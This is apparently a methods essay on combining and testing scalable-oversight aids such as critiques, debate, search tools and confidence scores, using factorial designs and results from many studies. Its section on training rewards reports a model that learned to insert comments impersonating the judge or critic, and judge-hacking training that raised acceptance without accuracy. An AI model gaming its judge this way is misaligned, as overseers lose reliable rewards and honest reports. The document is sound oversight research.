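| Smaller judge, original prompt | 66.1 | 84.6 | +18.5 |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 74.6 | 84.7 | +10.1 |
| Larger judge, original prompt | 80.1 | 84.7 | +4.6 |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 78.8 | 84.6 | +5.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

Adding a critique to the smaller judge with the original prompt raises the score by 18.5 points, and switching to the larger judge instead raises it by 14.0. If these gains added up, the larger judge with a critique would score 98.6. It scores 84.7, so the interaction is −13.9 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.5. The gains from the critique and the simpler prompt also overlap, with an interaction of −8.4 points.

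One-at-a-time tests would lead to contradictory conclusions here. An add-one test from the first row would show that all three changes are worth making, with gains of 18.5, 14.0 and 8.5 points. A leave-one-out test from the last row, with the critique included, would show that only the critique matters. Removing it loses almost 6 points, while going back to the smaller judge or the original prompt loses none.

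The scores with a critique barely change because the judges end up about as accurate as the critic, whose own agree-or-disagree verdicts score about 86 by the same measure. A better judge or prompt helps when the judge works alone, but a judge that follows the critic repeats the critic's mistakes. In this experiment the critic and the larger judge are the same model, so their mistakes almost inevitably overlap a lot. A critic from another developer might make different mistakes, leaving more room for a better judge to improve the scores.

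With the gpt-oss judge, however, the simpler prompt lowered macro-F1 in all four formats, by 2.4 to 6.9 points, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in a form the software couldn't read.

### What removing the rebuttals can show

In a full debate, both sides give further speeches after the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed these speeches, accuracy hardly changed. In the three pairings that debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94–99% of problems. The researchers conclude that a single critique provides almost all of the benefit of a full debate while using fewer resources.

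This is a leave-one-out test, so on its own it shows only that the later speeches add little once the judge has a critique. The study also includes the two cells needed to see what they do without one. A judge can see the answer alone, or the answer followed by the proposer's defence of it (consultancy). The error rates on the logic puzzles were:

| Judge | Answer only (%) | Answer and later speeches (%) | Answer and critique (%) | All three (%) |
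|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 20.0 | 19.3 |

The speeches reduced errors by 5.0 and 6.7 points without a critique, but by less than a point with one. So a team that uses a critic can drop the speeches, but a team without one shouldn't infer from the leave-one-out result that a defence of the answer would make no difference. The two sets of speeches aren't identical, because in consultancy only the proposer speaks. All of these differences are also imprecise, because there were only about 120 puzzles.

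For Opus 4.5, even the direction of the interaction depends on the measure. It is −6.0 points in accuracy, because the speeches help less when a critique is also present, but +1.7 in macro-F1. When Opus 4.5 was given only the proposer's defence, it accepted far more answers. Wrong rejections fell from 21.0% to 2.5% of all answers, while wrong acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Total errors fell, but a developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding wrong answers would consider this a worse result.

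More advocacy of the same kind did not substitute for a critic. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues used two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. This made no significant difference to the larger Qwen pairing (+2.1 points, p = .24) and made the smaller one worse (−5.6 points, p = .003).

### Debate and access to the evidence

Earlier debate experiments often withheld the evidence from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) mainly used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not, and found that debate beat consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the experimenters assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at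 random.

Debate had an advantage over a judge working alone on tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, but little or no advantage on tasks where everyone had the same information.

For the tasks with an article, Kenton and colleagues tested judges with the article, with a debate, or with neither. Judges with a debate did better than judges with neither, but not better than judges with the article. No judge had both, so this is an add-one test, and the interaction between debate and access to the evidence remains unknown, though it is probably negative. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier work, debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage, which suggests that debate had helped partly by giving the judge quotations from it.

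In these experiments, both the debaters and the judge also had a tool that checked whether a quotation appeared in the article. Because the tool was always available, the results include its effect but can't be used to measure it.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend. Compared with consultancy, debate made judges slightly less accurate when the AI system had chosen the right answer and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave people arguments for both sides, but Jain and colleagues detected no benefit from side-by-side arguments. As with explanations and sources, the best choice depends on how often the AI system is wrong.

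### A fact-checking tool that made debate worse

A small experiment in April 2026 did vary a tool within debate. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented continents, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both had a page-long description of the continent, which the judge could not see. After reading the debate, the judge could ask an "oracle" (another copy of the 70B model) whether the description supported a particular statement. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

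| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | not tested |

The figures are the percentages of debates that the dishonest side won. All but one come from 318 debates, three for each of 106 questions. The 70B judge's rise from 1.9% to 9.4% is too large to be due to chance. The 8B judge also got worse, by up to 7.5 points, but chance could explain that increase. Its starting rate was much higher, and three debates about the same question aren't independent.

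The zero in the last column comes from only 39 debates. A judge that loses 1.9% of the time without queries would lose, on average, fewer than one of 39 debates, so the zero doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none. The result is consistent with a tool harming judges only when they can't use it enough, but the sample is too small to establish that.

The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without the oracle and wrong with it. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge had picked a true or broadly true statement by the honest side, and the oracle's answer had undermined it. For instance, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The oracle answered no, but it should have answered "not addressed", because the text confirmed the payment and didn't mention a dispute.

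In about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side, then trusted that side more because the oracle had confirmed the statement. A more accurate oracle would fix the wrong answers about honest statements, but it would not prevent these mistakes.

This is almost the reverse of the invented example, in which debate shows the judge what to look up and search settles it. That works only if the judge picks the claim that decides the answer. The tool also had little room to improve the 70B judge's accuracy, which was already 98.1%.

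The experiment measures the oracle's effect only when judges also see a debate, where it is −7.5 points. It can't measure the interaction, because no judge used the oracle without a debate or answered without either aid. Suppose a judge with neither aid would be right 50% of the time. If two oracle queries raised that to 60%, the interaction would be −7.5 − 10 = −17.5 points, and debate would have turned a useful tool into a harmful one. If two queries lowered it to 45%, the interaction would be only −2.5 points, and the oracle would be harmful with or without debate. These cases call for different fixes, and running the two missing cells with AI judges would cost very little.

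### Research guidance and online search

Experiments with people have come closer to combining a critique with a search tool. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In one experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with the help of an AI chatbot. In a 2×2 design, half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, and half knew they could earn a bonus.

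People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the AI system alone. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, though in an exploratory analysis they helped when the AI system's initial answer was wrong. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect. Recchia and colleagues found broadly similar patterns when they separately analysed people who knew about the bonus and people who didn't, but they didn't report the interaction between arguments and bonus, even though the design had all four cells. Everyone used the chatbot, so the effect of the arguments without it is also unknown.

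*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, focuses on a larger experiment in which 106 freelancers assessed GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This guidance resembles a critique because it directs the judge to places where the answer might be wrong.

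The guidance didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74% (p = .19). Specialists reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-specialist towards the right answer.

People gave their probabilities before and after the online research, so the study can also show whether guidance changed how much the research helped. Research raised the log-odds people gave to the right answer by about 0.77 without guidance and 0.56 with it. The interaction of −0.21 means guidance removed about a quarter of the benefit of research. One possible reason is that people spent their limited time on unhelpful suggestions.

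The reported p-value for this interaction is below .001, but it probably overstates the certainty, because the statistical model allows people to differ in their average score but not in how much research changes their minds. For the overall change from before seeing GPT-4's answer to after the research, the same model gives p = .010 for the difference between the groups, while a simpler comparison using one average per person gives p = .09. The effect also appeared only in the first of two waves of participants. Everyone did the research after reading the answer, so the study compares scores before and after research and has no group that did none.

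Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI system and had taken this as support. A search tool may therefore need to be paired with an aid that suggests what evidence against the answer would look like. GPT-4's guidance was an attempt at this, and a better version might give a different result. Recchia also studied debate with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

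### Suggested answers, smaller questions and shared work

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two aids that could easily be used together, but never combined them. With top-2 assistance, people see the AI system's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. With subtask delegation, the AI system splits a question into smaller ones, passes those it is unsure about to a person, and assembles the final answer. The main comparison covers 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence.

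Individual people were right 28.4% of the time without help, 38.3% with top-2 assistance and 26.3% with delegation. GPT-5-mini alone was right 37.7% of the time. When several people voted on each question, top-2 assistance raised accuracy much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

The effect of delegation varied widely around its average. By majority vote, it raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that needed a web search. On the 17 questions about detecting deception, accuracy fell to zero. GPT-5-mini had broken the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, into smaller questions, none of which was about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Showing two candidate answers beside the smaller questions might have kept attention on the original question, which is a reason to test the aids together.

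Xu and colleagues conclude that top-2 assistance causes over-reliance, because it significantly raised accuracy where GPT-5-mini was right (17.4 points, p = .006) but not where it was wrong (5.3 points, p = .213). The gains differ by 12.1 points, but the p-values imply a standard error of about 7.6 points for that difference, so the evidence for an asymmetry is weak. The paper also states in one place that people using delegation saw GPT-5-mini's proposed answers to the smaller questions and in another that they didn't, so it is hard to know what the comparison with delegation isolates.

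The study does contain one complete two-by-two comparison, between top-2 assistance and sharing the work. Xu and colleagues shared the work by confidence, as Jain and colleagues had done. Sharing alone raised accuracy from 28.4% for unaided people to 39.1%, and top-2 assistance alone raised it to 38.3%. With both, accuracy was also 39.1%. If the gains had added up, it would have been 49.0%, so the interaction is about −10 points.

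This overlap probably has the same cause as the one between the critique and the stronger Qwen judge. Top-2 assistance mostly helped people adopt GPT-5-mini's right answers, and the sharing rule uses its answers directly. Once either one has supplied the information from GPT-5-mini's answers, the other adds little. Gains should be more likely to add up when the aids draw on different sources of information, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

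### The missing combined test

None of the experiments described here crosses debate, critiques, tool access and confidence displays in a single design. A full factorial would need 16 cells. The closest is the 2×2×2 design with the Qwen models, which includes only one of the four aids.

When researchers add another factor to a test of debate, they often choose a characteristic of the judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compares debate with consultancy for people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues found that judges who start with less confidence gain more from debate. These results help in deciding which judges should get a debate, but not whether those judges should also have a search tool.

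## Choosing the aids, the outcome and the judges

Before drawing up the cells of the missing combined test, researchers have to decide what counts as one aid, which combinations are worth running, how to score the judges, and who the judges should be. These choices affect the size, and sometimes the sign, of any measured interaction.

### How each aid should help

Health researchers who run factorial trials begin by writing down how each part of a treatment is supposed to work. CADIO, a research centre for this kind of trial, recommends stating which intermediate step each component should change, which theory supports this, and which components should interact. A planner can do the same for oversight aids:

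| Aid | What the judge lacks without it | What should change first | Expected interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A specific fault to look for | The judge examines the faulty step | Overlaps with a stronger judge |
| Search tool | A way to settle a factual claim | The judge looks up the claim that decides the answer | Works better with a critique |
| Quotations | The evidence behind an answer | The judge compares claim and source | Overlaps with search |
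| Confidence score | A reason to doubt some outputs more than others | The judge spends longer on low-confidence outputs | Works better with search |

The third column lists what the team should record. Suppose a search tool doesn't improve accuracy. If, according to the logs, judges never looked up the claim that decides the answer, the tool may need to be paired with a critique. If they looked it up and still chose wrongly, a critique probably won't help. The last column lists the interactions that the design must be able to estimate. Six aids form 15 pairs, and a team that expects only three or four of those pairs to interact may be able to use a much smaller design.

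### Splitting bundles into parts

Debate combines a critique of an answer, a defence of it and further replies, and a team could use some of these without the others. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared versions with different parts. They trained an AI model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with a critique, or the solution with a critique and a rebuttal. In preliminary experiments, adding the rebuttal brought no advantage with the standard judge, but it helped a weakened judge that had to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first. An experiment that only turns the whole debate on or off can't detect this difference in the rebuttal's effect.

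Something that looks like one factor can also be a bundle of several. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate after reading it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels and slightly lowered it in panels made up of copies of one model. But the judges in the mixed panels differed in both their AI model and the demographic persona they were given, and either difference could explain the gain.

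Every split adds cells, so it makes sense to separate only the parts a team might deploy separately. The team should hold everything else fixed and report it as part of the aid. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, because otherwise the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Their results therefore apply to short critiques.

### Combinations that make no sense

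Crossing every aid with every other produces some combinations that nobody would use. For example, a score of "62% confident" means little to a judge who can't see the verdict it refers to, and a rebuttal makes little sense without the critique it answers.

One solution is to nest one factor in another, so that each level of the first occurs with only one level of the second (*hassediagrams*, 2025). Here "score shown" and "score hidden" would occur only where the judge sees a verdict, much as Jain and colleagues showed quotations only with search results. The experiment can then estimate what a score adds to a verdict, but there is no interaction between the two to estimate.

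A planner can also merge the two aids into one factor with three levels: no verdict, verdict, and verdict with score. Crossing this factor with a critique gives six cells instead of eight and still tests whether the critique changes how much the score helps. Merging works well when one aid builds on another, as a rebuttal builds on a critique.

The third option is to keep the on/off factors and drop the cells that make no sense. For a verdict and a score, this leaves the same cells as merging but makes the analysis easier to get wrong. Suppose judges get 60% right with no verdict, 70% with a verdict, and 70% with a verdict and a score, so the score has no effect. An analyst who averages all the cells without a score gets 65%, compares this with 70%, and credits the score with 5 points that came from the verdict. Comparing only cells that differ in the score alone avoids this mistake. Dropping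 cells is more useful for isolated problems, such as a full package that takes judges longer to read than the time they have.

Some odd combinations need only a clearer explanation. Jain and colleagues told workers to read the confidence score as the likelihood that the displayed material had led the AI assistant to the right rating. Under that definition, a study could reasonably show the score beside quotations without showing a verdict.

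### Accuracy, errors and time

A study should report judges' accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether an aid helps judges accept right answers or reject wrong ones. If R is accuracy on right answers, W is accuracy on wrong ones, and p is the share of answers that will be right in deployment, then overall accuracy is pR + (1 − p)W. Interactions are weighted the same way, so they also depend on p. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the interaction between explanations and passages was about −13 points, but it would have been −7.5 points if only half of the explanations had been right.

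One kind of error may also be more harmful than the other. The proposer's defence of its answer cut the Opus 4.5 judge's wrong rejections by 18.5 points but raised its wrong acceptances by 11.7 points, so it is worth including only if a wrong acceptance is less than about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong acceptances are worse when the verdicts serve as training rewards, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrong rejections only withhold a reward.

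Macro-F1 is a reasonable summary when right and wrong answers are unequally common, but it changes with the mix of answers even if the judge's accuracy on each kind stays the same. A judge who assesses 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers correctly has a macro-F1 of 80 when half the answers are right and about 66 when 90% are. A macro-F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of how the judge will perform in deployment, whereas R and W can be reweighted to match the deployment mix.

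Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different outcome for their benchmark, the agent score difference. An AI system argues for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in another. The judge gives a probability to the answer argued for in each run, p(right) in the first and p(wrong) in the second. The outcome is log p(right) − log p(wrong), which is about 0.29 if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6.

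They object to accuracy because a gullible judge can score well as long as the AI system happens to be honest. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend, it chose the right one over 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would also be over 90% accurate but would have an agent score difference of zero.

In their small experiment, they used a variant of the formula that avoids infinite scores. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a judge with no help scored 1.24, a judge given a single argument they couldn't question scored 1.23, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. They concluded that letting the judge talk to the AI system makes the judge easier to manipulate. However, the consultants also had different instructions, under which their arguments didn't have to be correct. The experiment again didn't separate these two differences, so the judge's questions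 may not be the only cause of consultancy's low scores.

When judges only accept or reject answers, the nearest equivalent is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. This can be calculated from R and W, and it ranks packages in the same order as accuracy on a test set that is half right and half wrong answers. The benchmark differs mainly in that its wrong answers come from a system trying to persuade the judge. That suits a team worried about deception, provided that AI systems told to argue for a falsehood behave like ones that would do it unprompted. A team that wants to catch ordinary bugs should instead use wrong answers that the system gave by mistake.

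Some aids also take longer to use than others. At the pace of Si and colleagues' participants, a judge would check 60 claims an hour with an explanation but 24 with passages. If judges will have a fixed time per output in practice, the experiment should impose the same limit. The team should also name its main outcome before collecting data, because two reasonable measures can give interactions of opposite sign, as accuracy and macro-F1 did for Opus 4.5.

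### How the scale changes an interaction

Suppose judges get 60% of outputs right with neither of two aids, 75% with either one and 85.7% with both. In percentages, the interaction is 85.7 − 75 − 75 + 60 = −4.3 points, so the aids seem to overlap. But the odds, meaning the number of right judgments for each wrong one, are 1.5 with neither aid, 3 with one and 6 with both. Each aid doubles the odds whether or not the other is present, so the interaction in log-odds is zero. Counting errors gives a third answer:

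| Scale | Neither aid | Either aid alone | Both, if they did not interact | Both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage right | 60 | 75 | 90 | 85.7 |
| Odds of being right | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Percentage wrong, as a ratio | 40 | 25 | 15.6 | 14.3 |

(One aid alone cuts errors to 62.5% of their former level, and doing that twice would leave 15.6%.)

The same four results can therefore show that two aids overlap, act independently or reinforce each other, depending on the scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the size of one factor's effect must depend on the other factor on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. A claim that two aids don't interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

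Some interactions remain on any scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. No transformation can do this if a factor helps in one setting and harms in another. Kim and colleagues' estimate of the interaction between explanations and sources was also −4.3 points. Explanations helped slightly without sources and hurt slightly with them, so if those estimates were exact, rescaling could not remove the interaction.

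Converting percentages to odds, which have no upper limit, can also show whether a ceiling explains an overlap. In Si and colleagues' experiment, right explanations multiplied the odds by 4.3 without passages (61% to 87%) but by only 1.8 with passages (79% to 87%), so the ceiling can't account for all of the overlap.

The choice of scale should depend on the decision:

- **Choosing a package for a known workload:** use percentages, because they translate into numbers of errors. In the invented example, adding a second aid prevents 107 errors per thousand outputs, compared with 150 for the first, and the team can set this against the cost.
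- **Predicting results for easier tasks or better judges:** log-odds are usually a better starting point. If each aid still doubled the odds for judges who start at 90%, the first would add 4.7 points and the second 2.6.
- **Reducing rare and serious errors:** compare the error rates as ratios, because going from 2% to 1% halves the harm even though accuracy barely moves.

Berrington de González and Cox give an example of the first kind of decision. In a study of lung cancer, researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking. Compared with people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, people who only smoked had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed only to asbestos had 10.2 times, and people exposed to both had 43.1 times. The last figure is far below the 221 predicted by multiplying the first two, but reasonably close to the 30.9 predicted by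 adding the extra risks. The answer was no, because smoking added roughly the same absolute risk with or without asbestos.

Academic habit is a poor reason to pick a scale. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, note that psychologists tend to interpret interactions in log-odds, while sociologists and economists generally prefer probabilities. In their simulated example, a mentoring programme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. A company that wants to keep as many staff as possible should mentor those on site, even though the effect on remote staff is larger in log-odds.

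Log-odds are also useful for comparing judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gave AI judges and debaters Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point advantage means tenfold odds of winning. An aid that doubled a judge's odds would add about 120 points, so its effect can be compared with that of switching to a better judge. This comparison assumes that the aid helps judges of different strength equally, and the Qwen experiments with critiques suggest that it may not.

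### Human or AI judges

AI judges make large designs affordable. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from AI models for their October 2026 study. Its headline finding is that debate corrected people's mistakes but not those of weaker AI models, although the results for individual models vary a lot:

| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) | Change (points) | Odds multiplied by |
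|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | +16.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | +5.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | +3.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | −6.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | −24.8 | 0.3 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People gained about three times as many points as GPT-5.2, but the two gains are similar when measured in odds. GPT-5.2 was probably already right about many of the facts, which left it little room to improve. Limited room to improve doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma got worse.

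The human result also needs some caution, because people began below chance and the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%. Debate seems to have moved people away from a mistaken belief, but it's less clear that they could then tell which statement was true. Accuracy did not rise with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Even the ranking of the AI judges depended on the set-up. In another version, the researchers told each AI judge to start from either a correct or a mistaken general belief, which lowered initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then significantly raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 10 points, and GPT-4o, by 7, while GPT-5.2 gained only 1 point.

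This matters if a team wants to screen many packages with cheap AI judges and test only the winners on people. Screening with Claude Sonnet 4 would have eliminated debate, which appears to help people, while screening with GPT-5.2 would have kept it. A poor result with an AI judge is therefore weak grounds for dropping an aid that people will use. AI judges are better suited to finding faulty instructions, unreadable displays and outputs that are too easy or too hard. If a team uses them to choose among packages, it should try several models and run a few important cells with people, including the cell with no aids.

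If the final judge will be an AI model, the team should test that model. A cheaper one from the same family isn't a safe substitute, because Engels and colleagues found that judges' skill at debate rose with their general capability on three of four question sets.

### When the verdicts become training rewards

A test of judging uses a fixed set of outputs, but a model trained on the verdicts adapts to the judge, including the judge's mistakes. An error that affects one output in a hundred during the test can affect most outputs by the end of training.

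Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observed this in their mathematics experiment. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the true answers. The difference between the peaks with and without a critic is small, but the model trained with a critic also kept its gains, which is useful when nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

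The critic was also learning. Preliminary versions with a fixed critic did no better than versions without one, so a critique that helps in a one-off test might help little in training.

A judge can accept many more of a model's answers after training without the model becoming more accurate. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), training against one AI judge raised the share of a model's answers that the judge accepted on new problems from 57% to 91%. The accuracy of the model's most probable answers to those problems did not detectably improve. The smallest model's accuracy fell to 9% after training against one weaker judge and to 2% after training against another.

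Less accurate judgments can even train a better model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had AI judges assess answers to medical and scientific questions, either with true-or-false verdicts or with scores from 0 to 10. With the stronger judge, the scores agreed less often with the reference verdicts but trained the better model in seven of eight comparisons. The training method learns from differences in how several answers to the same question are rated, and true-or-false verdicts produced more ties. Most of the improvements were small, so the study is better evidence against relying on accuracy alone than for using scores.

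Accuracy still matters a lot. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to operate a phone using rewards from one of four sources. The most accurate source (94.6%) led to a success rate of 54.6%, and the next (92.2%) led to 45.4%. The other two tied at 88.8% accuracy and led to success rates of 42.6% and 39.9%. The better of those two made fewer wrong acceptances, which fits Elasky and colleagues' argument, but on the full set of tasks the difference disappeared by the end of training.

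*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that corrected labels raised a trained model's accuracy from 38.4% to 51.9% on 50 questions that physicians had answered. Those labels were fixed before training, so the model could not influence them by persuading a judge. Better labels are more likely to improve the trained model when they are fixed in advance than when a judge evaluates every new output.

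Training a model in every cell would take a lot of compute. An intermediate test that takes less is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the judge picks one. If the judge has exploitable weaknesses, a larger N gives it more chances to pick an answer that looks good but is wrong. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments, the selected answers kept improving, from 7.8 points above a single answer at N = 4 to 17.2 at N = 40, so selecting from 40 answers was not enough to make those judges fail. A team could run this test in every cell and then train models in only a few, such as the cell with no aids and those with the most promising packages.

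## Building full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial test of four aids needs fewer judgments than a one-at-a-time test to estimate main effects with the same precision, even though it has sixteen cells rather than five conditions. This is because every judgment counts towards the main effect of every aid.

### How one judgment counts several times

Suppose a team can collect 1,200 judgments and wants to test a critique, a search tool, quotations and a confidence score. In a full factorial, each of the sixteen cells gets 75 judgments. Judges have the critique in 600 judgments and not in the other 600. The other three aids are on equally often in both groups, so their main effects cancel out when the team compares the two averages. To estimate the search tool's effect, the team splits the same 1,200 judgments by whether judges had the search tool, which again gives two groups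 of 600.

In an add-one test, each of the five conditions gets 240 judgments. Comparing the critique with the baseline uses 480 of the 1,200 judgments, and the other 720 contribute nothing to that comparison.

Let N be the number of judgments, k the number of aids and s the standard deviation of a single judgment's score. (If judgments are simply right or wrong and accuracy is not far from half, s is about 50 percentage points.) The variance of a difference between two averages is s²/n₁ + s²/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of judgments behind them. This gives:

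- **Full factorial:** each average uses N/2 judgments, so the variance is 4s²/N.
- **Add-one with equal conditions:** each average uses N/(k + 1) judgments, so the variance is 2(k + 1)s²/N.
- **Add-one with a larger baseline:** the baseline appears in every comparison, so it should get more judgments than the other conditions. The variance is lowest when it gets √k times as many, and is then (1 + √k)²s²/N.

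| Four aids, 1,200 judgments | Variance of each effect | Standard error (points) | Judgments needed to match the factorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 4s²/N | 2.9 | 1,200 |
| Add-one, equal conditions | 10s²/N | 4.6 | 3,000 |
| Add-one, baseline twice as large | 9s²/N | 4.3 | 2,700 |

The add-one test therefore needs 2.5 times as many judgments, or 2.25 times if the baseline group is optimally sized. The same formulas apply to a leave-one-out test, where the full package serves as the baseline. All of these formulas assume that judgments are independent and equally variable in every condition.

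Health researchers often quote a larger saving. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, the plan for a trial of five components, gives a sample size of 512 people for the factorial and 2,560, five times as many, for five individual experiments. The individual experiments need that many because each has its own control group. If they shared one control group, they would need 1,536 people, three times as many as the factorial.

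The advantage also applies only to main effects. If the team wants to know what a critique adds when judges have nothing else, it needs a simple effect, and only two of the sixteen cells measure that directly. With 75 judgments in each, the standard error is 8.2 points, far worse than the add-one test's 4.6. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) accordingly lists whether the research questions concern main effects or simple effects among the main considerations in choosing a design. (Main effects also average over combinations that nobody may want to use, an objection that matters for deciding when to test one aid at a time.)

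### Four aids in eight cells

A fractional factorial leaves out some of the cells. With the same 1,200 judgments, an eight-cell design puts 150 in each cell, and the variance of a main effect is still 4s²/N. A fraction therefore has fewer cells to set up but needs as many judgments for the same precision. It is worth using when each cell takes a lot of work to set up, for example because it needs its own materials or separately trained judges. If software can switch the aids on and off independently, the full factorial may take hardly any more work.

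A fractional design gives up the ability to separate some effects. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, shows an extreme case, a chemical experiment whose runs all use either 250° with 1.0% catalyst or 200° with 1.5%. Temperature and catalyst always change together, so their effects on yield are aliased, meaning that no analysis can separate them. A well-built fraction avoids this for main effects and confines aliasing to effects the team expects to be small.

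To build a half-fraction design for four aids, we label the critique A, the search tool B, the quotations C and the confidence score D, and code each as +1 for on and −1 for off. We then list the eight combinations of A, B and C and set D to the product A × B × C in each. This rule, D = ABC, is called the generator.

| Aids switched on | A | B | C | D = ABC | A × B | C × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
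| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Critique, confidence | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Search, confidence | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Critique, search | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Quotations, confidence | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Critique, quotations | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Search, quotations | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All four | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

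The eight cells are the ones with an even number of aids on. Each aid is on in four cells and off in four, and each on/off combination of any two aids appears in two cells, so the main effects aren't confounded with one another.

The last two columns are identical. To estimate the interaction between critique and search, an analyst adds up the scores in the cells marked +1 under A × B, subtracts the rest, and divides by two. The interaction between quotations and confidence uses the same calculation, so the result is the sum of the two interactions. If critique and search reinforce each other by 6 points while quotations and confidence overlap by 6, the estimate is zero.

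A little algebra finds all such pairs without a table. Any letter multiplied by itself is 1, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D gives 1 = ABCD, which statisticians call the defining relation. Multiplying that by any effect gives its alias:

- AB = CD, so critique × search is aliased with quotations × confidence.
- AC = BD, so critique × quotations is aliased with search × confidence.
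- AD = BC, so critique × confidence is aliased with search × quotations.
- A = BCD, so the main effect of the critique is aliased only with the interaction of the other three aids, and the same goes for the other main effects.

Textbook appendices such as *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* list the same aliases for this design, so a planner rarely has to derive them.

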